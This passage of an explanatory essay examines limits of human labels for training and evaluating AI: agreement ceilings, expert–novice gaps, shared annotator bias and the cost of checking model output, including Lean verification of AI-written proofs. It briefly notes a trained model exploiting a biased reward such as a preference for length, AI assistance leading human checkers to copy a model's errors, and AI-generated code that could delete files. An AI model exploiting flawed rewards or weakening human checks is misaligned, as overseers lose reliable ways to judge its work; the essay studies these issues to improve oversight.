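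That conclusion is too strong. The study includes pairs with only two votes, and for those, split-half agreement is the agreement between two people, which is the lowest value the ceiling can have. If every pair had two votes and every vote were a choice between two scenes, the ceiling could be as high as about 90% with 81.6% agreement. The model's score is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 69.4% to 91.8%.

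A more direct approach is to estimate the lowest possible error from the vote shares. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) averages the smaller share over all items. If 20% of annotators choose the less popular answer to an item, even the best model will disagree with a randomly chosen annotator 20% of the time on that item. This works when the shares are accurate, but shares based on only a few votes exaggerate consensus. If three annotators each answer by tossing a coin, they are unanimous a quarter of the time and otherwise split 2–1, so the method estimates a lowest error of 25% when the real figure is 50%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this bias shrinks as the number of labels per item grows.

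Vote shares from a few annotators give a biased estimate of the lowest possible error, and most datasets have too few labels for that bias to shrink much. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examined GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with emotion labels from about 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a public classifier disagreed with a random annotator 38.8% of the time. The uncorrected vote shares put the lowest possible error at 25.8%, 13 percentage points below the classifier's. One standard correction for small samples puts it at 39.1%, which would leave the classifier no room to improve. Across all of Inoshita's methods, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, though a share can't exceed 1. The only conclusion that held under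 every method was that this share is at least about a third.

When annotators give scores instead of choosing labels, the highest correlation a model can reach with the average score depends heavily on how many scores are averaged. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates that a single rating of how safe a street looks has a reliability of only 0.138, where 1 would mean no noise. Under the standard formula, this limits a model's correlation with one person's rating to about 0.37. The paper's ceiling for average ratings is about 0.75, which corresponds to roughly eight ratings per image.

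Researchers can also avoid most of the problem by testing only on items where all annotators agree, since the ceiling there is close to 100%. Some of those agreements are still luck. In an example from Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, with a kappa of 0.8. Up to 125 of the 900 could be coin-flips that happened to match, at 95% confidence. If five annotators all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa is only about 0.64, but no more than 5% of the 660 are likely to be coin-flips, so the dataset with the lower kappa gives the cleaner test. However, such a test leaves out borderline answers, which a reward also has to score.

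### When disagreement has a pattern

All these ceilings concern how well a model can match annotators. Developers usually care more about how well it matches the truth, which depends more on the kind of disagreement than on the amount. Reidsma and Carletta showed this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), using simulated data for which they knew the correct labels.

Each of their 3,000 items had one feature with five possible values, and one correct label out of five. They varied the strength of the link between feature and label in eight steps. To imitate a human annotator, they corrupted the correct labels, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items against both the corrupted labels and the correct ones.

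When the annotator's mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. The mistakes contained no pattern to learn, so the network could avoid reproducing them even at very low kappas. The usual test, against the annotator's own labels, understated the network's performance because it counted some correct answers as wrong.

The result reversed when the simulated annotator overused the least common of the five labels. The network learned to overuse it too. When both wrongly gave an item that label, the network's answer was scored as correct, so at low kappas its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. When the link between the feature and the label was very strong, this inflation began only below a kappa of about 0.55. For moderate and strong links, it began within the range from 0.67 to 0.8 that researchers in the field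 usually tolerate. For a weak link, it could begin above 0.8, so even a kappa of 0.8 does not rule out an inflated score.

Overusing a label is a realistic mistake. Reidsma and Carletta's example is the word "yeah" in a conversation, which can signal agreement or only that the speaker is listening. An annotator who leans towards one reading will apply it hundreds of times. Similarly, annotators comparing a language model's answers might prefer the longer one whenever the choice is close. A reward model trained on their judgments would learn to prefer length, and this would count as accuracy in a test against the same annotators. Reinforcement learning makes such an error more damaging because the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

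The simulation makes random mistakes equally likely on every item. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman object that real mistakes concentrate on hard items, and that hard items probably resemble one another. Even if annotators guess at random on hard items, their labels can then form a local pattern that a model learns and applies to similar easy items. The two researchers also report that more data may not remove this effect for one popular learning algorithm. Low agreement is therefore safest when disagreements are spread evenly over the data, which researchers can check only if they keep the individual labels.

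Reidsma and Carletta propose testing for patterns by taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and checking whether one annotator's label helps predict the other's. For example, if one annotator often marks rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels both types correctly, then "yes/no" from the first will often go with "rhetorical" from the second among their disagreements. Such an association means that the disagreements contain a pattern a model could learn. Finding no association does not prove that the disagreements are random, because there may be too few of them, or the pattern may not show up in the pairs of labels.

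The test needs at least three labels, because when annotators disagree on a two-label task, one annotator's label always determines the other's. A simple alternative for such tasks is to count the disagreements in each direction. In Artstein and Poesio's example of 100 utterances, annotator B chose "statement" where A chose "request" 20 times, and the reverse happened 10 times. If neither annotator leaned towards a label, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time, so the example is only weak evidence of bias.

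### Telling error, bias and taste apart

Careless errors, shared biases and differences of taste each affect the best score a model can reach differently, but two labels per item are rarely enough to tell them apart.

| Source of the labels' faults | If the same person labels again | If more people label | Effect on a model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The label often changes | The majority settles on the right answer | The model can beat individual annotators and be closer to the truth than its score suggests |
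| Shared bias | The label stays the same | The majority settles on the wrong answer | The measured score is higher than the true one |
| Difference of taste | The label stays the same | The split remains | The ceiling is real, unless the model knows whose taste to serve |

Two tasks with the same 71.4% agreement can have different ceilings. Suppose that in the first task every item has a correct answer, and each annotator gets a random 17.3% of the items wrong. A model scored against a random annotator can reach at most 82.7%, even if it learns to be right every time. In the second task, people's tastes are stable but divide them evenly on 57.2% of the items. The ceiling is 71.4%, and there is no correct answer to learn. Retest agreement, which is how often annotators give the same answer when they label an item again, would be 71.4% in the first task and 100% in the second.

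Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe annotators who marked metaphors in a text and, when asked to look again four to eight weeks later, withdrew some of their own marks. The researchers attribute the withdrawals to doubts about hard cases, not to carelessness. Distinguishing the two requires looking at which items changed, because careless annotators also make mistakes on easy items, while doubts cluster on particular items and affect several people.

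Records of who gave which label help separate annotator error from ambiguity in the items. Inoshita used them to estimate how often each annotator gives a label unrelated to the item. The average was 25.7% for a dataset on irony and 15.1% for one on offensive language. Irony appeared to be the more ambiguous task before this noise was corrected for, but afterwards the lowest possible error rates were nearly equal, at 13.9% for irony and 13.7% for offensive language. Much of the extra disagreement about irony was therefore probably annotator error. However, with around five annotators per item, the method can't fully distinguish the effect of removing noise from small-sample bias.

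Differences of taste should appear as stable groups or habits. Zhu and colleagues looked for camps among their designers by counting cycles, in which the majority prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random raters would produce a cycle on 21.1% of prompts, compared with 6.2% to 15.0% for the designers, depending on the criterion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common taste, partly hidden by individual noise, and that the results rule out camps. The low rates are good evidence against random rating, but not against two camps. If three designers always ranked the images one way and the other two always ranked them the opposite way, the three would always be the majority and there would be no cycles.

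Comparing the same people across many items is a more direct test. If there are two camps, some pairs of designers will agree much more often than others, whatever the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found one designer who belonged to the most-disagreeing pair on all five aesthetic criteria, which suggests that this designer has unusual taste or standards. Another test is to train a model on one annotator's labels and see whether it predicts that person's new labels better than other people's. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a study that found this. Such a result shows that the annotator has a consistent habit, but not whether that habit is a legitimate preference or a mistake.

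Shared bias is the hardest of the three to find because it can leave no disagreement to analyse. If all the annotators mistake a confident tone for accuracy, they will agree with one another and with their own earlier labels, and hiring more people like them will only strengthen the majority. Finding the error takes evidence that does not depend on the same impression, such as a known answer, a later outcome, or the judgments of people with enough training to check the content.

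## The gap between expert and novice judges

Researchers can have experts judge the same answers as novices to look for mistakes that the novices share. Measuring the expert–novice gap requires three numbers from these judgments: agreement among experts, agreement among novices, and agreement between the two groups.

Suppose experts mark answers as right or wrong, and each expert makes random errors on 5% of them. Two groups of novices mark the same answers, and each novice misjudges 30% of them. In one group, the errors are random. In the other, everyone follows the same faulty rule, so they all misjudge the same answers.

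| | Novices with random errors | Novices with a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with each other | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Novices agree with each other | 58% | 100% |
| Experts agree with novices | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy of one novice | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority of 25 novices | 98% | 70% |

Novices' errors can be random or come from a shared faulty rule. Experts agree with novices equally often in both cases, so only the agreement among novices distinguishes them. A developer can fix random errors by hiring more novices, but this doesn't help when the novices share a rule. Their perfect agreement then makes them look like ideal judges, and a reward model trained on their labels would learn the faulty rule too.

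| Experts with experts | Novices with novices | Experts with novices | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Novices can do the judging |
| High | Low | In between | Novices are inconsistent, and averaging many of them may help |
| High | High | Low | The groups use different standards, or one group shares an error |
| Low | Low | Low | The question is unclear, or no settled standard exists |

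The kappa between the groups counts as "low" in the third column when it falls below the value predicted from the kappas within each group. If both groups judge the same quality and their errors are independent, it should be about the square root of the product of the two within-group kappas. In the example with random errors, the within-group kappas are 0.81 and 0.16, which predicts 0.36 between the groups and matches the actual value. In the example with the shared rule, the prediction is 0.90 but the actual value is still 0.36. A shortfall like this is a sign that the groups differ systematically.

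### Judging emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured all three numbers on replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Judges rated each reply on three factors: Soothe (comforting the person), Reframe (offering another way to see the situation) and Endorse (agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame). The experts were two raters from a university counselling programme. The novices were 94 American adults, about three of whom rated each reply.

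| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Layperson with layperson | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| *Estimate: one layperson with one expert* | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| *Prediction if both groups share a standard* | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The first three rows come from the paper and use two different statistics. The figures for pairs of laypeople are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between replies. The other figures are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones. With the weights used here, the two statistics usually give similar values on the same data.

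A bigger problem is that the third row compares average ratings, while the first two compare individual ratings. Averaging keeps what the raters have in common and cancels some of their individual noise. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For Soothe, averaging three laypeople's ratings raises reliability from 0.27 to 0.53, and averaging two experts' ratings raises it from 0.80 to 0.89. Averaging explains how laypeople could seem to agree with experts about Endorse (0.41) slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (0.40).

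The last two rows remove this effect. On Soothe and Reframe, agreement between the groups is about a fifth lower than expected if both used the same standard, so laypeople and experts may have understood these factors somewhat differently. Endorse shows no such shortfall, which suggests that laypeople were mostly inconsistent. These estimates are rough, especially for Endorse, where the 95% confidence interval for agreement between the experts runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

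Laypeople also tended to overlook endorsement. By majority vote, they caught only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked, though they agreed with the experts on 86% of the cases where both saw none. GPT-5.6 endorsed more when Chi and colleagues told it to reply as a close friend than when they told it to reply as a therapist, yet in their overall ratings laypeople found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Training a model with a reward based on those ratings would therefore do almost nothing to reduce endorsement.

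### Crowdworkers, coders and models

Novices also tend to rate more generously than experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared three experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Across 21 questions about the support, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts' median rating. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but the median of the values in its table is 0.33.) Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For example, one supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive, but one crowdworker marked it as validating emotions and another as demonstrating understanding.

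Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their ratings closes the gap, but the evidence on training is mixed. Annotators with an hour's training fell short of the experts when judging whether a reply explored the person's feelings. But on whether a reply expressed warmth, their kappa with the experts' median was 0.70, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.56.

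In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), the three researchers, all PhD students, served as the more skilled judges. They, 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models labelled texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven studies where the researchers agreed most with one another (an average alpha of 0.61), every model except the oldest reached an alpha of between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the researchers' own alpha averaged only 0.28, and those models reached between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did on both sets of studies. All three groups disagreed most about the same texts, so part of the low agreement came from the texts and instructions. When the researchers rewrote one study's vague instructions, their agreement with one another rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Low agreement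 among experts can therefore mean that the question needs rewriting. The researchers had no joint training, and they note that a trained team would probably agree more.

In these studies, models came closer to the skilled judges than crowdworkers did. Kumar and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.60 between a model and the experts, and two models in the emotional-support study reached 0.63 to 0.72 against the experts' average. But other automated judges agreed poorly with experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), an AI judge built with experts' guidance reached a kappa of 0.79 with experts on spotting bad sources, while two built without it reached 0.30 and 0.03. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared automated judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas and found no correlation above 0.35. Noise in the experts' ratings may partly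 explain the weak correlations.

### When the groups prefer different outputs

A gap matters most for training when it changes which output scores highest. Machine translation provides an early example. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same translations from 0 to 6. For each of two language pairs, the study compared ten sets of translations, some by people and the rest by machines.

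Professionals and crowdworkers ranked the ten sets of English-to-German translations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.94, where 1 means identical order. For Chinese to English, the correlation was only about 0.34. The professionals ranked both of those human translations at least 0.26 points above the best machine, while the crowdworkers ranked a machine first and one of the human translations seventh. The crowdworkers' ten averages spanned only 0.28 points, so their exact order is partly chance. But random errors should mostly cancel over 2,000 segments of text, and crowdworkers who shared the professionals' standard should have noticed that the human translations were better.

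Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to rate. In the German data, professionals ranked a deliberately free human translation above every machine translation, while crowdworkers ranked it below two of them. Crowdworkers may also miss subtle faults. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), which re-examined a claim that machines had matched human translators, cites an 11-language project in which crowdworkers consistently scored machine output higher than professionals did.

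Expert and novice readers have disagreed about whether human or AI fiction is better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had writers from leading US graduate programmes and three AI models imitate famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. When the models worked from a prompt, 28 readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred the human passages for quality (odds ratio 0.13, equivalent to choosing the AI passage about 27% of the time), while 516 college-educated general readers preferred the AI passages (odds ratio 1.82, or about 57% of the time).

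General readers barely agreed with one another about quality (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers). Even with such low agreement, a developer who takes majority votes can amplify a small preference that the readers share. If every general reader had a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage in every pair, the majority of 101 readers would choose it more than 90% of the time. A reward built on those votes would train a model to write in the way that trained readers disliked.

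The gap also depends on what the groups compare. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, both groups now preferred the AI passage for quality, with trained readers choosing it 58% of the time and general readers 70%. Developers should measure the gap again as a model improves, because a gap found on early outputs may shrink or reverse.

### A gap in answering

GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice science questions, measures a related gap in how well people answer questions, rather than how well they judge answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding questions on which they later recognised flaws. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes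 per question on average. Guessing would score 25%.

These results suggest that an outsider could rarely check an answer by solving the problem on their own. Following someone else's worked solution may be easier, but GPQA didn't test that. The gap doesn't make GPQA hard to use in training, because a program can check a multiple-choice answer instantly once experts have written the key.

Models now score far higher than either group did. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page was 95.45% on September 1, 2026. Vals AI no longer adds new models to that page because scores have levelled off near the maximum.

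The 65% and 34% are expert and non-expert scores on the full GPQA set, although Artificial Analysis presents them as scores on Diamond. Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so those experts would score 100% on it by construction. Choosing items on which the groups differ exaggerates the gap, so a fair measurement uses a random sample of items from the task.

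### Measuring the gap fairly

A fair comparison also gives both groups the same instructions, time and tools, and compares equal numbers of ratings. Few studies do all of this. Freitag and colleagues collected three professional ratings per segment but only one from the crowd. In the emotional-support study, laypeople used a simplified version of the experts' rubric and saw three replies each, while each expert rated at least 60 and had more chance to practise. Part of any gap measured this way comes from these differences in conditions rather than from expertise. Researchers should also state who counted as an expert, since a counselling trainee and a psychiatrist with 20 years' experience may judge differently.

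*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) found that agreement among novices alone is a poor guide to the gap between novices and experts, whose time is expensive. Crowdworkers and medical experts marked the passages in summaries of clinical trials that described the patients, treatments and outcomes. Agreement was higher among experts (0.74, 0.68 and 0.57 for the three kinds of passage) than among crowdworkers (0.52, 0.43 and 0.41). The researchers then scored each sentence by how far the crowdworkers' labels differed from the experts' labels, or from a model's labels where there were none from experts. These scores correlated only weakly with agreement among crowdworkers, at 0.30 to 0.34. Crowdworkers mostly marked correct passages but missed many others.

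Help from AI can hide the gap as well as reduce it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items with reliable answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The most common answer among three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% when people also saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong when tested separately, while it rose by 7.3 percentage points on the rest. There was a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with assistance from Google's Gemini, which split each task into parts and filled in many of them. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of assistance, so other differences may have contributed.

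If people copy the model's mistakes, they will agree more with one another but become less useful as a check on it. This would be especially harmful if the assistant shared blind spots with the model in training. Experts may be susceptible too. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos before and after seeing an AI judge's scores and explanations. Their alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. *EduPanel* treats the rise in agreement as independent evidence that the AI helped, but people who see the same scores tend to converge on them even if the scores are wrong. When the reference ratings came from people who had not seen the AI's output, the average error fell by 0.05 to 0.10 points instead of 0.14. Developers can guard against this by collecting ratings from both experts and novices before anyone sees AI output.

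### When experts disagree or share a bias

Experts aren't always a reliable reference. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health messages with a shared rubric. The intraclass correlations for their ratings ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Averaging their ratings could produce a compromise that none of them would endorse.

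The counselling raters in the emotional-support study agreed with each other much more than the psychiatrists did, perhaps because they mostly judged whether a reply contained a particular behaviour, while the psychiatrists judged how safe and how good a response was. Experts who disagree about whether a reply is good may still agree about which behaviours it contains. Developers can therefore ask experts about specific behaviours and decide separately which behaviours to reward.

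Individual experts can also change their minds. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had experts score business proposals again after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. This is weak evidence of instability, because the published percentages could come from a sample of eight scores.

Experts may agree because they trained in the same school and share its biases. When experts agree with each other, novices agree with each other and the two groups differ, we can't tell from the three numbers which group is wrong, and the experts may be following a faulty rule. In the fiction study, the trained readers had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own, so they may have favoured a style that their programmes teach. Researchers can check for this kind of bias by recruiting experts from several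 schools and calculating the same three numbers for two schools instead of for experts and novices.

Another check is to ask the people the answer is meant to serve. Kumar and colleagues had ratings from people who had asked for support, and on six questions these agreed more with the crowdworkers' ratings (median kappa of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). They caution that the support seekers and crowdworkers may both simply have been generous. Even so, experts have a clear advantage only in judging whether a reply follows a theory of good listening, which is a different question from whether it made someone feel heard. If a developer wants a model to write stories that general readers enjoy, those readers are the right judges, and their disagreement with trained writers reflects a difference in taste rather than a mistake to correct.

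## The cost of checking relative to the cost of producing

Expert judges usually charge more than novices, so a developer who wants reliable verdicts has to consider their price. The cost ratio is the cost of checking an answer to a stated accuracy, divided by the cost of producing it. Wei gives three examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, so its ratio is close to 0. Checking someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, so the ratio can be near 1. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, so the ratio can exceed 1.

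The ratio of checking cost to production cost means little without the accuracy of the check. Suppose an answer costs $10 to produce, and a reviewer who charges $2 judges 70% of answers correctly. The ratio is 0.2. If reviewers make independent errors, a majority vote needs 31 reviewers to reach 99% accuracy, which costs $62 and raises the ratio to 6.2. If they all make the same mistakes, adding reviewers may never achieve 99%, and the developer needs a different kind of check.

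A check's accuracy can be misleading, because if 70% of the answers are right, someone who approves them all unread is also 70% accurate without spending any time on checking. It is therefore better to report the check's false positive and false negative rates along with the ratio.

### Fixed and marginal costs

Some checking costs are fixed, meaning that a developer pays them once, however many answers there are. Writing an answer key, a set of tests or a rubric is a fixed cost. The marginal cost is what each further answer adds, such as a moment of computing or an hour of a reviewer's time. For n answers to the same task,

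cost ratio = (F/n + m) / p

where F is the fixed cost, m is the marginal cost of a check and p is the cost of producing an answer.

Suppose a programmer who earns $60 an hour spends three hours writing tests for a coding exercise, so F is $180. Running the tests on one solution costs $0.001. Each solution comes either from a person, who takes an hour to write it, or from a model, at a cost of $0.10. The programmer could instead check each solution by reading it for 20 minutes, which costs $20.

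| Solutions checked | Tests, human solutions | Tests, model solutions | Reading, human solutions | Reading, model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1,800 | 0.33 | 200 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 600 | 0.33 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 18 | 0.33 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 0.0015 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0.028 | 0.33 | 200 |

Writing tests for a single solution costs three times as much as solving the exercise, but the ratio of checking cost to production cost falls towards zero as the same tests are used on more solutions. From the tenth solution onwards, testing is cheaper than reading. When a model produces the solutions, checking becomes cheaper than producing only after about 1,800 of them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run sampled 16 answers per question, and at 16 solutions the ratio would still be above 100. Developers therefore save a great deal by training on competition problems,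 because the organizers have already paid for the answer keys and tests.

The table assumes that tests and readers are equally accurate, which they may not be. Catching rarer bugs with more tests raises the fixed cost and barely changes the marginal cost, whereas a reader has to spend longer on every solution to catch them, which raises the marginal cost.

Even after preparation, much of the work of checking each answer can remain. In Wei's example, "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players lets a checker confirm many answers immediately, but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on it. Similarly, a person or a model using a rubric must still read every answer.

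### Cheap production and expensive review

*GDPval* provides measured costs for 220 professional tasks. Experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, worth $361 at the median wages for their occupations. Other experts took 109 minutes, or $86, to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times as fast as the experts and at 1/474 of the cost. The table gives the resulting cost ratios, assuming a person's work takes as long to assess as a model's.

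| Producer | Production time | Production cost | Cost ratio in time | Cost ratio in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 404 minutes | $361 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 minutes | $0.76 | 24 | 113 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 minutes | $0.07 | 88 | about 1,200 |

The cost of checking is the same in every row. The ratio rises from 0.24 to 113 because production became cheap while people still did the checking. GPT-4o is older and weaker than GPT-5, and its ratio in money is more than ten times as high only because its attempts cost less. A high ratio can therefore mean that a task is hard to check or that it is cheap to attempt, and readers need both costs to tell which.

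Two expert reviewers agreed only about 71% of the time, so another expert would often dispute an $86 verdict. For the main results, three experts graded each attempt, which at $86 each would cost $258, or 0.7 times what a person charges to do the task. *GDPval*'s automated grader is faster and cheaper, but it agreed with experts only 66% of the time.

The 109 minutes include some time spent learning what the task required, because *GDPval* timed each grader's first assessment of a task. Later assessments of the same task should be quicker. The comparison with 404 minutes is also rough because software recorded the review times, while the experts estimated their own completion times.

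*GDPval* uses these figures to ask whether an expert saves time by trying a model first. The expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough, so the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the human completion time and w the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work. For GPT-5, w was 39%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Including review and rework reduces a 90-fold speed advantage to a factor of 1.12. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would be slower than without a model.

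Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H. When M is small, this threshold is roughly the cost ratio for human work, 0.27. Whether to delegate therefore depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the task by hand, not on the ratios of 24 and 113. Review also limits how much time better models can save. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every attempt, even an instant model that never needs correction would make the work only 3.7 times as fast. The calculation omits the consequences of mistakes that reviewers miss, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

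### Choosing a unit

Checking GPT-5's work takes 24 times as long as producing it and costs 113 times as much. The cost ratio is higher because an hour of the model's work costs much less than an hour of an expert's. Money allows human and machine work to be compared in the same unit, but the result changes whenever wages or computing prices do. Expert hours are more useful for judging whether enough qualified reviewers exist.

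Token counts work well for comparing checking with producing when models do both, provided the models are similar in size. A model with 400 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) needs less than a hundredth as much computation per token as one with 70 billion.

Elapsed time matters in reinforcement learning because the algorithm needs rewards before it can update the model. Reviewers who work in parallel shorten the wait without reducing the total hours of work. Parallel review can't shorten some checks. In another of Wei's examples, proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

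### Checking 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by its commercial product ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

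The three hours cover only the published results. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published results on about 9% of them. If each failed attempt used as much computation as a success, the model used about 32 hours per success. The work of telling successes from failures belongs in the cost of checking.

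If a specialist spent one 40-hour week on each of the 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take about 14 working years. Computers can do part of this work when a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a machine can verify. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language.

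Even with a Lean check, a person must confirm that the code states the theorem in the paper. Xena's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the mistake quickly.

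Other statements take far longer to read. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code because Lean's main library lacks the necessary definitions. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed so would mistake a valid proof of a different statement for a proof of the main result.

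Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Xena post describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory, and a successful one on a machine lent by Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check also required isolating the code from the rest of the computer, since AI-generated code could in principle delete files. Most proofs are much smaller. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through, so even this check is slightly less than perfectly accurate.

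OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This alone is weak evidence that Lean helps, because all three withdrawals came from one error and 55% of the manuscripts had no code. A better reason to trust Lean is that a proof with a sign error in a necessary step won't compile. The quick withdrawal is also little evidence that the other 719 manuscripts are correct, since finding one mistake takes much less work than showing that there are none.

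The fixed cost of formal checking has fallen because AI can now translate proofs into Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Someone who understands both the formal statement and the intended theorem must still compare them. As translation takes less work, this comparison will make up more of the total cost.

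### How much a model gains by checking its own answers

A model can also check its own work. To measure how much this helps, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model score them and kept those with high scores. It defines the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Unlike the cost ratio, this gap does not measure expense.

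Suppose 40 of 100 answers to a question are right, and the model keeps 30 of these along with 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. More generally, if a share p of the answers to a question is right, and the model keeps a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The gap depends on how often the model answers correctly as well as on how well it checks. The same checker would add only about one point on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time, and a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. In the example, it is 20/60, or one third.

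Song and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all the methods of checking their own answers. With one stable method, in which the model reasoned before scoring each answer, the relative gap grew with the computation used to train the model. The table gives results on two other tasks for two sizes of Qwen-2, an open model.

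| Task | Model size | Accuracy before selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 7 billion | 29.1% | −0.05 to 0.8 points |
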